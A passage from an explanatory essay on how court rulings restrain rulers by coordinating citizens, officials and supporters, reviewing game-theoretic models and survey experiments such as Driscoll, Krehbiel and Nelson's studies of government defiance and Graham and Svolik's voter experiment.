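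None of these experiments involved an actual legal rule. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, added one to a property dispute while holding sanctions and the law's legitimacy constant. The rule made people more willing to comply only if the dispute had an element of coordination, with both sides wanting to avoid some outcome such as violence. This test separates coordination from respect for the law better than the earlier ones, because respect should have had some effect in either kind of dispute. However, the study measured what people said they would do, and McAdams and Nadler think the test would be very hard to repeat in the field, where a rule that attracts attention usually also carries penalties and commands respect.

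### An institution that only broadcasts judgments

If a court's main contribution is a shared verdict, an institution that only announces verdicts should still be able to change how people behave. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, built an evolutionary model of such an institution. Its members watch how people treat one another and announce who is in good standing, but they can't fine or reward anyone.

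In each round, every person can give up an amount *c* so that someone else gains a larger amount *b*. Under Stern Judging, the model's main rule for judging people, a person gets good standing by helping someone in good standing or refusing to help someone in bad standing. Everyone else gets bad standing. Some people are discriminators, who help only those in good standing, and some are defectors, who never help anyone. Over time, people copy whichever strategy yields more.

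If everybody relies on private judgment, cooperation collapses. People see different events and make occasional mistakes, so they disagree about who is good. Suppose Anna refuses to help Carl because she thinks badly of him. Ben, who thinks well of Carl, now thinks badly of Anna, and when he next refuses to help her, her friends think worse of him. In the model this continues until half the population thinks well of any given person, however that person behaves. Helping others then brings no advantage, and defectors take over.

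With one public judge who makes a mistake with probability *u*, discriminators help one another a fraction 1 − *u* of the time. They can resist an invasion by defectors if

*b*/*c* > 1 + 2*u*/(1 − 2*u*).

If the judge is wrong in one case out of twenty, discriminators help one another 95% of the time, and the benefit of helping has to exceed what the helper gives up by only about 11%. The judge doesn't need to be wiser than anyone else for this to work. A public mistake wrongs one person, but everybody shares it, so people still agree on how to treat him.

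The result supports Law's idea that public agreement has value apart from any power to enforce it, but it's a weaker guide to courts that confront rulers, because nobody in the model can close the institution down. Rapid gossip can also produce agreement without a court. Even the institution in the model needs protection, because its members live on a tax that people have a motive to dodge, and the members can earn more by selling good reputations. Kessinger and Plotkin find that regular audits can control both problems.

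### Popular and unpopular rulings

A ruling is of little use if nobody will act on it, and scholars disagree about whether a court has to please the public to be effective. Mittal and Weingast think it largely does, because citizens will rally behind a ruling if they value it and expect others to do the same, and both are more likely when the court stays close to public opinion. Unpopular rulings therefore fail to create focal points, and they also invite retaliation. Citing legal scholar Barry Friedman's history of the US Supreme Court, they note that Americans have impeached a justice, packed the Court, stripped it of jurisdiction and regularly defied its orders.

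They see a trade-off between keeping public support and keeping the freedom to adapt. A court that never departs from what elected politicians want can't set new focal points when circumstances change, so they don't recommend complete deference. In their account, the Court does best to follow the public's considered judgment rather than its passing enthusiasms. It can tell the two apart by ruling, watching the response and ruling again.

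In Law's view, unpopular rulings may strengthen a court. If the government and the public comply with a ruling that many people dislike, everyone learns that the court can prevail against opposition and expects it to prevail again. No one can learn this from compliance with a popular ruling, because people might have done what the court ordered anyway.

In a hypothetical example, citizens think their court is equally likely to be strong or weak. Governments always obey popular rulings, but they obey unpopular ones 90% of the time if the court is strong and 30% of the time if it is weak. Citizens therefore expect a 60% chance of compliance with the first unpopular ruling. If the government complies, the probability that the court is strong rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, and the expected chance of compliance with the next unpopular ruling also rises to 75%. If the government defies the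 court, the probability that it is strong falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5%, and the expected chance of compliance falls to 37.5%.

An unpopular ruling is thus a gamble, and on average it leaves expectations unchanged, since 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 37.5% = 60%. A court can expect to gain from such rulings only if it predicts better than the public when the government will back down. This somewhat weakens Law's argument, but it also explains why a court that chooses its confrontations well could become more powerful through rulings that most people dislike.

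Mittal and Weingast mainly address whether an unpopular ruling can rally people, while Law addresses what people learn if the government obeys it. Both positions could be right, since unpopular rulings might usually fail but still be valuable to the court when they succeed.

Bush v. Gore seems at first to favour Law. On 12 December 2000 the Supreme Court stopped a recount of Florida's votes, which left George W. Bush the winner of the presidential election. Al Gore conceded the next day, although he said he strongly disagreed with the ruling. Mittal and Weingast use the case to show how firmly established the Court is as the body that chooses focal points. They cite Friedman's finding that the decision troubled many people, but that the public quickly deferred to it and the Court regained high bipartisan support within a year.

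Bush v. Gore is hard to reconcile with a rule that unpopular decisions fail, but it was not unpopular in the sense that matters to Mittal and Weingast. They treat opinion as spread along a line, with the court safest near the middle. In this case, voters had split almost evenly between two candidates, and there was no middle candidate to choose. The recovery in the Court's standing is also weak evidence against the rule, because the attacks of 11 September 2001 happened in the same year, and Americans' trust in government rose sharply after them.

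The case also resembles a hawk-dove game more than Weingast's game. Two men claimed one office, and each side had reason to prefer defeat to a prolonged fight over who was president. Even a spinner can coordinate the two sides in such a game. Gore's supporters had to stand down, but they did not have to take the risks of resisting a ruler. Their acquiescence therefore shows that the Court could end a dispute, which is much easier than rallying people against a sitting president.

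In McCulloch v. Maryland (1819), the Court upheld Congress's power to create a national bank and barred Maryland from taxing it. Mittal and Weingast cite it as a ruling that raised the stakes of politics, because its broad reading of Congress's powers alarmed several states. They link the ruling to noncompliance and eventually to nullification, the claim that a state may refuse to apply a federal law it considers unconstitutional. Later in 1819, Ohio officials entered a branch of the bank and took more than $100,000 to cover a state tax. In 1824 the Court ruled that they had to return the money. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to renew the bank's charter and denied that the Court's opinion on the bank's constitutionality bound him.

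This fits Mittal and Weingast's view in the short run. But McCulloch later became one of the foundations of American constitutional law, so an unpopular ruling can apparently become a focal point over time. The case doesn't clearly support Law's argument either, because that argument requires widespread compliance and Ohio defied the ruling within months. The Court in McCulloch was also enlarging the national government's powers. Neither case shows whether citizens would rally behind an unpopular ruling against the ruler.

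Ura's *Majoritarian Judicial Review* summarizes broader evidence from studies of American politics. Congress is more likely to accept rulings that strike down federal laws when the public has more confidence in the Supreme Court, apparently because politicians fear a backlash. In one study, however, higher confidence went with more attempts to take cases out of the Court's jurisdiction. Confidence in a court also isn't the same as approval of a particular ruling. Ura argues that voters who distrust their representatives may want an independent court to check those representatives, and may accept some decisions they dislike in order to have one. That would give a court room for unpopular rulings, and more room when people trust politicians less.

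Testing the two theories against each other would require measuring what people expect of one another. Before and after an unpopular ruling, researchers could ask citizens whether they approve of the court and whether they think others would support it if the government defied the ruling. If Law is right, government compliance should raise expectations of support even where approval falls, and the court should find it easier to win compliance in the next unpopular case. If Mittal and Weingast are right, expectations should depend on each ruling's popularity, and past compliance should add little. The comparison would be most informative for courts that can't choose their cases, since a court that can will mostly take cases in which it expects compliance. Researchers could also run a version of Cason and Mui's game with an announcer who sometimes recommends what most players dislike.

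### How a court acquires the power

The theory seems circular. If people act on a ruling only because they expect others to, a new court has no record to create that expectation, because nobody has acted on its rulings yet. Kessinger and Plotkin leave the question of how their institution is founded to political science, but the political scientists mostly describe courts that already have some standing.

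The objection is not decisive, because people can come to expect obedience without having seen it before. In Schelling's example, the traffic lights at a crossroads have failed and a bystander steps in to direct cars. The drivers have never seen him before, but they obey him because they don't want to crash and he is the only person giving signals that all of them can see. The spinner in McAdams and Nadler's experiment had no track record either. Across all the experiment's conditions, compliance was already 70% in the first round and showed no steady trend after that.

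A written constitution can give a court this initial prominence by naming it as the body that settles disputes. The court can then build on its record. McAdams and Nadler suggest that legal announcements beat competing messages partly because they get more publicity and partly because people see them as legitimate. If people follow the announcements for these reasons, legal officials also gain a reputation for predicting how disputes will end, which makes the next announcement more convincing.

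This works best where both sides want an answer, as two neighbours or provinces might in a boundary dispute. A ruler who has just exceeded his powers would often prefer no answer, so a court needs another way to survive its early encounters with him. Mittal and Weingast, again following Friedman, describe a tacit bargain in the United States in the early 1800s. Judges from the defeated Federalist party avoided blatant partisanship, and in return the victorious Republicans left the courts a limited independence. In Marbury v. Madison (1803), for example, the Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down acts of Congress, but its judgment gave President Thomas Jefferson's administration no order to defy.

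Governments may also support a court because it is useful to them. Ura describes a line of research, going back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, that treats the court as a partner of the governing coalition. It can strike down old laws that the coalition dislikes or enforce national policy on reluctant states. This helps to explain why rulers let courts grow, but it only partly explains how courts become able to constrain them. As the numerical example suggests, citizens learn little about a court's strength when a government obeys rulings that suit it. Sooner or later the court has to prevail in a case that the government badly wants to win, and its earlier record gives only limited assurance that it will.

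Some courts fail at this point. Russia's constitutional court had operated for about two years when President Boris Yeltsin, angry that it could check his power, suspended it in 1993. According to Epstein and Knight, the judges couldn't resume work until nearly two years later, under a new constitution. Other courts have waited for better moments. Epstein and Knight cite research on Argentina's Supreme Court, which tended to side with the government when it was united and often ruled against it when it was divided. When a government is divided, some officials may refuse to help the ruler defy a judgment, so a young court that waits for such a division may win compliance before the wider public has learned to expect it.

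## Officials and the ruler's own supporters as the audience

A ruler who wants to defy a court needs other people's help. Officials have to collect the tax that the judges struck down or guard the prisoner they ordered released, and party leaders or generals have to keep backing him while the dispute lasts. These people and the general public are the ruling's audience, meaning everyone who could harm the ruler by responding to it together. Even without public protests, a ruling may still work if it coordinates a few hundred officials or a few dozen allies.

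### Officials who watch one another

Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model a ruler who relies on administrators, such as police officers and soldiers, to carry out his policies. The ruler first chooses a policy, which may be within or beyond a legal limit. The administrators then decide, at the same time, how much effort to put into it, and more effort always helps the ruler. If the policy is illegal, an administrator may later face prison, dismissal or a ban from public office. Her risk depends on how likely the ruler is to fall, how likely a new government is to hold her to account, and how much effort she put in.

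The crucial assumption is that the ruler is less likely to fall if the administrators work hard for him. This makes their choice a coordination game. If they all work hard to carry out the order, the regime will probably survive and nobody will face trial. If most of them do little, it will probably fall, and the few who worked hard will risk trial.

In the paper's numerical example, an administrator puts an effort of 2 into a lawful policy and (4 − *T*)/(2 + 4*T*) into an unlawful one, where *T* is her chance of being penalized. Because *T* depends on what her colleagues do, the same law and penalties can produce two stable outcomes. In one, average effort is 1.876 and *T* is about 3%. In the other, average effort is 0.592 and *T* is about 84%. If administrators expect an average effort above about 1.32 from one another, they end up near the higher figure, and if they expect less, they end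 up near the lower one.

The ruler in this example gains one unit for each unit of average effort and loses one for each unit by which policy falls short of what he wants. If he obeys the law, he gets the full effort of 2 but has to stop at the legal limit. If he breaks it, he gets the policy he wants, but administrators put less effort into carrying it out. He therefore obeys as long as the policy shortfall is no greater than the effort he would lose, which is 0.124 if administrators coordinate on high effort and 1.408 if they coordinate on low effort. About nine-tenths of the larger figure comes from coordination. Dragu and Polborn chose the numbers to show that this is possible, so the example doesn't indicate how large the share is in practice. Penalties are also still necessary, because if *T* were zero, administrators would put in an effort of 2 whatever their colleagues did, and the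 law wouldn't restrain the ruler at all.

Law can give administrators a focal point. A ban on torture can lead each officer to expect that the others won't carry out an order to torture someone, but only if the ban is common knowledge. Publicity therefore helps restrain rulers, which gives them good reason to keep illegal policies secret. Rulers can also isolate their forces. *Following orders*, an OpenGlobalRights article based on later work co-written by Dragu, gives the example of a housing complex that Syria's Bashar al-Assad built for military officers in a Damascus suburb, which helped keep outside messages from reaching them. The article recommends publicising cases where members of the security forces have disobeyed.

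The model has no court, because everyone in it already knows which policies are legal. Real officials often receive an order along with an assurance that it is lawful. A public ruling undermines that assurance for all of them at once, and it can also help them agree on when to stop cooperating. In another of Dragu and Polborn's examples, the legal limit is 1.8 and the ruler wants 3, but administrators keep working hard on anything up to 2. The administrators restrain the ruler, but he still exceeds the legal limit. He chooses 2, which gives him a payoff of 0.876, compared with 0.8 if he obeyed the law.

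This mechanism can work without any protest, which is its main advantage over the game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. It still depends on the public indirectly, since officials must think that the ruler could fall. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* finds that repression becomes a coordination game among the ruler's agents once dissent is strong enough to threaten him, and that expectations can restrain repression most in regimes between autocracy and democracy. Dragu and Polborn point to the Arab uprisings of 2011. Rulers lost power in Tunisia and Egypt, where soldiers did not use force against the protesters, and stayed in Bahrain and Syria, where soldiers did. These cases show how much a ruler's survival depends on soldiers, but not whether the soldiers' decisions depended on what they expected one another to do.

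### Why a leader may want a court that can depose him

A leader also needs supporters who will take risks to put him in power and keep him there. He can promise to reward them, but once he has won, he can do without them for a while and will be tempted to keep the money. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader's promises are credible only if his supporters can judge together how he treats them. They need a court, in the old sense of a gathering place for a prince's leading followers, or a council that does the same job.

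In one of Myerson's examples, the ruler collects 90 a year (taking the model's unit of time to be a year) and a challenger appears once every five years on average. Each supporter, whom Myerson calls a captain, bears a cost of 5 whenever he fights. The ruler and his challenger have 30 captains each, so each side wins half the time. A captain will fight for a promise of 2.5 a year. At that wage, a place on the winning side is worth 10, and a half chance of getting it just covers the cost of fighting. Paying all the captains takes 75 a year and leaves the ruler 15. The ruler's position is worth 100 to him, after allowing for the risk of defeat and discounting future income by about 5% a year.

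Whether he keeps his promises depends on what happens if he doesn't:

- If each captain knows only about his own dealings with the ruler, the ruler can cheat them one at a time, and the others will go on fighting for him.
- If the captains meet and compare notes, cheating one of them loses him the support of all, but he doesn't need it until the next challenger arrives. He can keep the whole 90 a year until then, which is worth 360 to him. Since 360 is more than 100, he would cheat, and the captains can see this in advance.
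- If losing the captains' confidence brings him down at once, cheating gets him nothing, and he pays.

Before his first battle, a leader with the last kind of court has an even chance of winning a position worth 100, so his prospects are worth 50. Without such a court, he can't recruit anybody against a rival with 30 captains, and his prospects are worth nothing. Because he must compete with rivals, he gains by giving his supporters the means to remove him. If rivals had only ten captains, he could recruit some of his own without any court, though he would still do better with one.

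A court this strong could ask for more than 2.5 per captain, but Myerson assumes that the leader can set terms that favour him before the first battle. If the captains insisted on equal shares, they would want fewer partners, and the equilibrium force would fall from 30 to 18.

This court protects only its members. The ruler can rob everyone else without losing the captains' trust, and the captains may share the proceeds, as group B does in Weingast's game. Myerson thinks supporters will also defend a constitution if they see breaking it as cheating one of their own. This is more likely if the leader won their trust while professing to obey the constitution. Supporters of a leader who rose through bribery or private violence have less reason to be shocked when that leader breaks it.

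Myerson treats Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, who terrorised their own courtiers, as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them. Such a tyrant makes his followers suspect one another so that they can't coordinate against him. This is a large exception, because a ruler may accept a court while he is fighting for power and destroy it once he has won.

### How the three audiences differ

| | Citizens | Officials | Supporters |
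|---|---|---|---|
| How many must act | Often hundreds of thousands, or several large groups | Enough of those whose work the order requires | A few dozen, sometimes fewer |
| What they can withdraw | Votes, labour, taxes and public order | The work of carrying out the order | Help against the next rival |
| What a lone refusal costs | The risk of arrest or injury | A job or, for a soldier, perhaps his life | Office, income and access, and under a tyrant his life |
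| How easily the ruler can replace them | He can't, but he can favour a different group | Easily, unless their skills are scarce | Only as fast as newcomers come to trust him |

A court ruling probably does least to help the ruler's supporters coordinate, because they meet often and can find out for themselves what the others think. Officials are more scattered, and one who refuses an order alone can be punished even when the law is on their side. Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025) explains that US federal employees may refuse orders that break the law and can appeal if they lose their jobs for it. In 2025 a court barred DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, from Social Security records. Brookings' *When told to break the law must feds just follow orders* reports that many employees still gave DOGE access because they were afraid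 of being fired, and that they probably didn't know they could refuse. A ruling against the government evidently isn't enough to make officials refuse if they don't know their rights or expect to be the only ones refusing.

Refusing an unlawful order is safer if officials expect lawful government to return soon. In the model in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech, 2018), a government that goes back to obeying the constitution is not allowed to punish anyone for having refused such an order. If officials are confident that the government will go back, many refuse, so it gains less from the violation and does go back. If nobody expects the constitution to last, few officials refuse, so the government gains more from the violation and continues it.

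The ruler's ability to replace people limits this mechanism. In Dragu and Polborn's model, the ruler depends on the average effort of a fixed body of administrators, but a real ruler can choose which people to use. If an order takes 40 people to carry out and the ministry employs 400, nine out of ten can refuse and the ruler will still have enough. He can also appoint relatives or members of his own ethnic group in advance. They will suffer if the regime falls whatever they do, so the prospect of punishment makes them fight harder to keep it in power. Replacement is slower when the work takes years to learn, although AI systems able to do that work could remove this obstacle.

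Supporters are harder to replace because a newcomer won't fight for a ruler he doesn't trust. If the ruler could hire new captains freely, he would have no reason to pay the old ones. In Myerson's model, a leader without a court must win over each new captain with an advance, equal to five years' pay if challengers appear every five years. If there is a court, its members have to watch whom the leader recruits.

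Officials whom the ruler can replace may still influence the other audiences. On 20 October 1973 Nixon ordered his Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding the White House tapes. Richardson resigned, his deputy William Ruckelshaus also refused, and the next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox that evening. The refusals barely delayed Nixon, but they showed the public that two of his own appointees would not carry out the order. Three days later, after a public outcry, his lawyer agreed to hand over the tapes the courts had so far ordered him to produce. A quiet resignation has less effect, since it only frees the post for someone more willing.

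### Fear of punishment or expectations about colleagues?

Officials may refuse unlawful orders simply because they fear prison. This explanation overlaps with the coordination account, since a regime that survives is unlikely to prosecute officials for obeying it, and its survival depends partly on what their colleagues do. But some liability doesn't depend on colleagues. A working court can quickly fine an official for contempt, and a foreign court may try a torturer decades later.

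Comparing countries won't settle the question because, as Dragu and Polborn point out, a country with harsher penalties may have a less law-abiding government if its officials expect one another to obey the ruler.

An experiment could vary what officials know about one another while holding their liability constant. In some offices, each official would privately sign for a letter explaining that a court has ruled a certain kind of order unlawful and that she is personally liable for carrying it out. In other offices, someone would read the same letter aloud at a staff meeting, where everyone would sign for it. If liability explains refusals, refusal rates should be similar in both groups. Officials who attended the meetings should be more willing to refuse if expectations about colleagues matter. Researchers could also tell a random half of the officials how many of their colleagues had said,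 in an anonymous survey, that they would refuse. This information should not affect officials moved only by conscience or fear of prison. For ethical reasons the orders would have to be hypothetical, so either experiment would measure what people say they would do.

In *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, an experiment with US servicemembers, a pro-democracy message from members of both parties in Congress made participants more willing to disobey unlawful orders, while one from military leaders had no effect. Neither message changed the law on obeying orders, so legal liability alone doesn't explain the result well, although participants may have thought that Congress would protect them. The coordination account doesn't explain it well either, because soldiers would presumably learn more about what other soldiers will do from their commanders than from politicians.

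Many officials may not weigh either consideration. Žgur (2026), in *The obedience dilemma*, argues that training and routine teach them to respond to whoever gives an order, without thinking about its content. The main example is from Slovenia, which became independent in 1991. In February 1992, local officials there removed more than 25,000 people, most of them from other parts of the former Yugoslavia, from the register of permanent residents. They lost the right to live in the country, and with it their access to pensions and healthcare. The officials acted on an unpublished circular from the interior ministry, and there is no record that any of them refused. Žgur assumes that the officials could have known the instruction was unlawful.

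These officials' obedience is good evidence that officials don't resist spontaneously, but weaker evidence about whether a ruling would have coordinated them. The statute was vague, the courts at first upheld the removals, and the constitutional court didn't rule against the legislation until 1999. Habit would be a much more convincing explanation for their obedience if they had struck out the names despite a well-publicised ruling against doing so.

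## When citizens are divided over the ruling

In most democracies, a ruler depends most on the people who voted for him. They like his policies and may distrust the judges, and resisting him would mean siding with their political opponents. They resemble group B in Weingast's game, which acquiesces because it benefits from the ruler's transgression. If a ruling persuades only people who already oppose the ruler, it may not stop him, so the coordination account depends on at least some of his supporters responding to the ruling.

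### Defying a court during the pandemic

Driscoll, Krehbiel and Nelson (2025), in *The Efficacy of Judicial Review*, used survey experiments to test how people respond when a government defies its constitutional court. They showed randomly chosen respondents different versions of a story and compared their answers. They based the stories on the COVID-19 pandemic, which made them believable because governments in many countries were taking similar emergency measures on uncertain legal authority.

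Their Vaccine Approval Experiment covered 1,900 people in Germany between 15 and 29 October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available to the general public. Everyone read that the government planned to release a vaccine the following week, although the legally required final safety tests were incomplete. A control group read nothing more. Some respondents also read that the Federal Constitutional Court had prohibited the release and that the government would go ahead anyway. Others read that the Court had authorised it. The government released the vaccine in every version, so differences in the answers come from what respondents read about the Court, not from the policy.

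Respondents then said whether they supported the government's action, whether they thought it a legitimate exercise of power, and how likely they were to get the vaccine. Driscoll and colleagues combined the answers into a scale of acceptance from 0 to 1. The average was 0.49 in the control group and 0.50 when the Court had authorised the release, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading about the defiance lowered acceptance by 0.08, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, a person from the control group would be more accepting than a person who read about the defiance about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the defiance had no effect.

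A court seems able to reduce support for a government's action but not to increase it. A ruler who takes control of a court can stop it from ruling against him, but its approval probably won't win anyone over.

### Independent and captured courts

In July 2021 Driscoll and colleagues ran a second study, the Lockdown Experiment, in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland. The story was about a new variant of the virus that resisted existing vaccines. The national executive announced a month-long lockdown with a night-time curfew, a ban on gatherings of more than five people, and substantial fines. Respondents read one of four versions:

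- *Control:* the story ended there, with no court involved.
- *Defied:* the country's constitutional court (in the United States, the Supreme Court) ruled against the lockdown, and the executive went ahead anyway.
- *Approved:* the court allowed the lockdown, and the executive went ahead.
- *Obeyed:* the court ruled against the lockdown, and the executive dropped it.

The ruling parties in Hungary and Poland dominated the constitutional courts at the time, and the public in both countries knew it. The table shows differences in average acceptance on the same 0–1 scale.

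| | Defied, compared with control | Approved, compared with control | Obeyed, compared with defied |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.08 | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Germany | −0.09 | +0.02 | No significant difference |
| Hungary | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Poland | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.10 |

Only the American and German figures in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column are. Driscoll and colleagues conclude that a government faces consequences for defying a court only if the court is independent and the public sees it as independent.

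The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Each figure in the first column has a standard error of about 0.03, so the 0.04 difference between the United States and Poland has a standard error of about 0.042. Averaging the two countries in each pair gives a gap of 0.045 between the pairs, with a standard error of 0.03, which could still easily be due to chance. The pairs also differ in how respondents viewed their national executive. About 58% of the American respondents and 65% of the German ones had a favourable view, compared with 34% in Hungary and 28% in Poland.

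The proposed explanation is that people can't trust a captured court to tell them what the constitution requires. This is convincing when the court rules for the government, but less so when it rules against the government. Suppose a citizen thinks a lockdown is equally likely to be constitutional or unconstitutional. An independent court would strike down 80% of unconstitutional lockdowns and, by mistake, 20% of constitutional ones. If it strikes this one down, she should raise her estimate that the lockdown is unconstitutional from 50% to 80%. A captured court might strike down only 10% of unconstitutional lockdowns and 1% of constitutional ones. A ruling against the government from that court should raise her estimate to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. The figures are invented, but in general people should take notice when a court loyal to the government rules against it. Perhaps Hungarian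 and Polish respondents had stopped listening to their courts altogether, or found the story too hard to believe.

The results in the last column may reflect Hungarians' and Poles' views on lockdowns rather than concern about whether a government obeys its court. Obedience meant there would be no lockdown, which gave anyone who disliked lockdowns a separate reason to approve. In Poland, acceptance was higher when the government obeyed than in the control group, as one would expect if many Poles didn't want a lockdown.

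Courts may also differ less from legislatures in this role than the main results suggest. Other respondents read a version in which the national legislature, instead of the court, objected to the lockdown. Defying the legislature reduced acceptance by 0.07 in Germany, close to the 0.09 for defying the court. In Poland it reduced acceptance by a significant 0.06, while defying the court had no significant effect. The drops in the United States (0.04) and Hungary (0.02) were too small to distinguish from chance.

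### The ruler's own voters

The drop in acceptance varied widely with respondents' commitment to the rule of law, which Driscoll and colleagues measured with four questions. In the Lockdown Experiment, defiance reduced acceptance by 0.12 among the most committed third of Americans and 0.16 among the most committed third of Germans. People with little commitment hardly reacted.

The drop was also somewhat larger among people who approved of the executive. Opponents had little acceptance left to withdraw, since they already disliked the lockdown or the leader. Among the most approving third of respondents, acceptance fell by 0.08 in both the United States and Germany. This fits the coordination account, which requires group B to respond to the ruling. However, Driscoll and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and the difference between supporters and opponents wasn't statistically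 significant in either country. In Hungary the pattern was, if anything, reversed. The book's text reports no penalty there at any level of approval, but its regression results show a significant drop of 0.07 among Hungarians with the lowest opinion of the government.

Joe Biden was president in July 2021, so most of the Americans who approved of the president were probably Democrats. To separate the effect of party from that of one particular leader, Driscoll and colleagues used the Mandatory Vaccine Experiment, which they had run about four months earlier in the United States and Germany. In its story, the head of a nearby state's government ordered all adults in the state to get vaccinated. The researchers randomly varied this leader's party and whether the high court had approved or prohibited the order. The leader enforced the order in every version. The outcome was again a 0–1 scale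 of acceptance, but a question about voting for the leader replaced the one about complying.

| | US, own party's leader | US, other party's leader | Germany, own party's leader | Germany, other party's leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court approved | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Court prohibited, leader defied it | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Cost of defiance | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

All four drops in acceptance are statistically significant. Germans were somewhat easier on their own party's leader, while Americans were, if anything, slightly harder on theirs. Americans who read that their own party's governor had defied the court accepted the order about as much (0.45) as those who read that the other party's governor had the court's approval (0.47). The ruling therefore had an effect despite partisanship, but that effect wasn't clearly larger than the effect of partisanship.

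The experiment may not have put much strain on party loyalty. A vaccine mandate did little for the governor's party, and many Republicans opposed such mandates whoever imposed them. A harder test would use an order that benefits the leader's supporters at their opponents' expense, such as one redirecting school funds to districts that voted for him.

Another experiment, in Germany, Hungary and Poland, varied the party of the politicians who had challenged a vaccine mandate in court. Driscoll, one of the three researchers, told Grossmann in a March 2025 interview (*Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*) that the litigant's party had not undermined their main finding either. People apparently didn't dismiss a ruling just because a rival party had asked for it.

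The researchers were correcting the book's proofs during the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term, and Nelson feared it described a world that no longer existed. In late February they surveyed Americans again. Nelson told Grossmann that Trump lost no support among Democrats for ignoring a court, because they were already upset about what he was doing. Any loss of support had to come from Republicans, and not many of them objected. He also stressed that the effects reported in the book were modest and limited to certain people.

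These were early impressions of a survey about a week old, but later data suggest the same thing. In Penn State's *Professor's new book examines public perceptions of independent courts*, Nelson said that Democrats and Republicans had been equally committed to the rule of law throughout the research for the book, but that newer, preliminary data suggest a split. If the split is real, the finding that partisanship doesn't matter much may have depended on a consensus that is now weakening. Nelson and his colleagues are running follow-up experiments on recent rulings against the Trump administration.

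### What voters will give up

People lose nothing by telling a survey that they accept a government's action less. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) instead asked 1,691 Americans to make 16 choices each between two candidates for a state legislature. The survey ran in August and September 2018. The candidates' party, economic and social policies, age, profession and other characteristics varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position. For example, a Republican candidate might have said that the Republican governor "should ignore unfavorable court rulings by Democrat-appointed judges".

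On average, undemocratic positions reduced a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 percentage points. Support for ignoring court rulings reduced it by 14.1 points, more than any other undemocratic position except prosecuting journalists. But when Graham and Svolik looked only at combinations of party and policy that resemble real elections, the average reduction was 3.5 points.

Party loyalty explains much of the leniency. In contests between the parties, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate held an undemocratic position. When their own candidate held one, 54.8% still did. That drop of 8.3 points means that about 13.1% of the candidate's would-be supporters abandoned him. Graham and Svolik also estimate that voters punished their own party's violations about half as severely as the other party's. Democrats and Republicans did this to the same degree.

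The model behind the experiment explains how voters can sincerely dislike undemocratic behaviour and still vote for candidates who engage in it. A voter whose ideal policy is *x* loses α(*x* − *y*)² if she votes for a candidate with policy *y*, where α is the weight she gives to policy. She loses a further δ if the candidate violates a democratic principle. Suppose policies run from 0 to 10, α is 1, δ is 4, and the voter's ideal policy is 5.5.

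Suppose a voter stands at 5.5 on a policy scale, and her loss from voting for a candidate is the squared distance between them, plus 4 if he promises to ignore the courts. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, she prefers the one at 6. If he promises to ignore the courts, her loss from voting for him is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, compared with 2.25 for his opponent, so she switches. Now suppose the candidates stand at 2 and 8. If the candidate at 8 makes the same promise, her loss from voting for him is 6.25 + 4 = 10.25, compared with 12.25 for his opponent, so she stays with him. She cares about democracy equally in both elections. In the first, everyone between 4 and 6 would reject an undemocratic candidate from either side, while in the second only those between about 4.7 and 5.3 would.

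This largely reconciles the two sets of findings. The experiments on defiance measure reactions to a single act, which is closer to measuring δ. Graham and Svolik measure what people do after weighing δ against everything else they want from a politician. A supporter whose acceptance falls from 0.80 to 0.72 after her party's governor defies a court may mean it and still have no intention of voting for the other party. The Mandatory Vaccine Experiment did include a question about voting, but it described no rival candidate, so respondents could turn against the governor without helping anyone they liked less.

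The stories also differed in ways that could push the results in the other direction. Graham and Svolik's candidates only said that a governor should ignore certain rulings, whereas Driscoll and colleagues described an executive who was defying a particular judgment, which may be more alarming. A candidate-choice experiment in which one candidate had already defied a court would help separate the two explanations.

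Even a small number of defectors can matter. A party that would have won 52% of the vote in a two-party race falls to about 45% and loses badly if 13.1% of its voters switch to its rival. With the more realistic 3.5-point penalty, that party still loses narrowly, but one that would have won 55% stays in power. The electoral threat therefore weakens as a party's lead grows.

Graham and Svolik also studied a real election that resembled their experiment. On the eve of a 2017 special election for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Absentee voters had already cast their ballots, so they served as a control group. The assault reduced Gianforte's vote share by about 3.6 percentage points among election-day voters, but by less in more Republican precincts, and he won the seat. An assault isn't defiance of a court, but the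 result suggests that the modest penalties in the experiment weren't just a product of asking hypothetical questions.

### When there is more than one signal

All the experiments on defiance told respondents about one ruling by one high court, with no dissenting judges and nobody attacking the decision. Nelson himself called this a best-case scenario. In a real dispute, the ruler also speaks to the public and often calls the judges partisan. His opponents may then rally around the ruling while his supporters rally around his claim that it is illegitimate. As each camp coordinates around its own focal point, it becomes harder for the two to coordinate with each other.

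A ruler can deter resistance by attacking the court even if the attack persuades nobody, as long as one group thinks it may have persuaded the other. In the version of Weingast's game where the ruler takes 3 from both groups, A should challenge him if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will too. Suppose that after the ruling A puts the chance at 50%. The ruler then gives a speech to B's members calling the judges political hacks. If A now puts the chance at 25%, it won't challenge him, even though its own opinion of the court hasn't changed and B's members may not have believed the speech.

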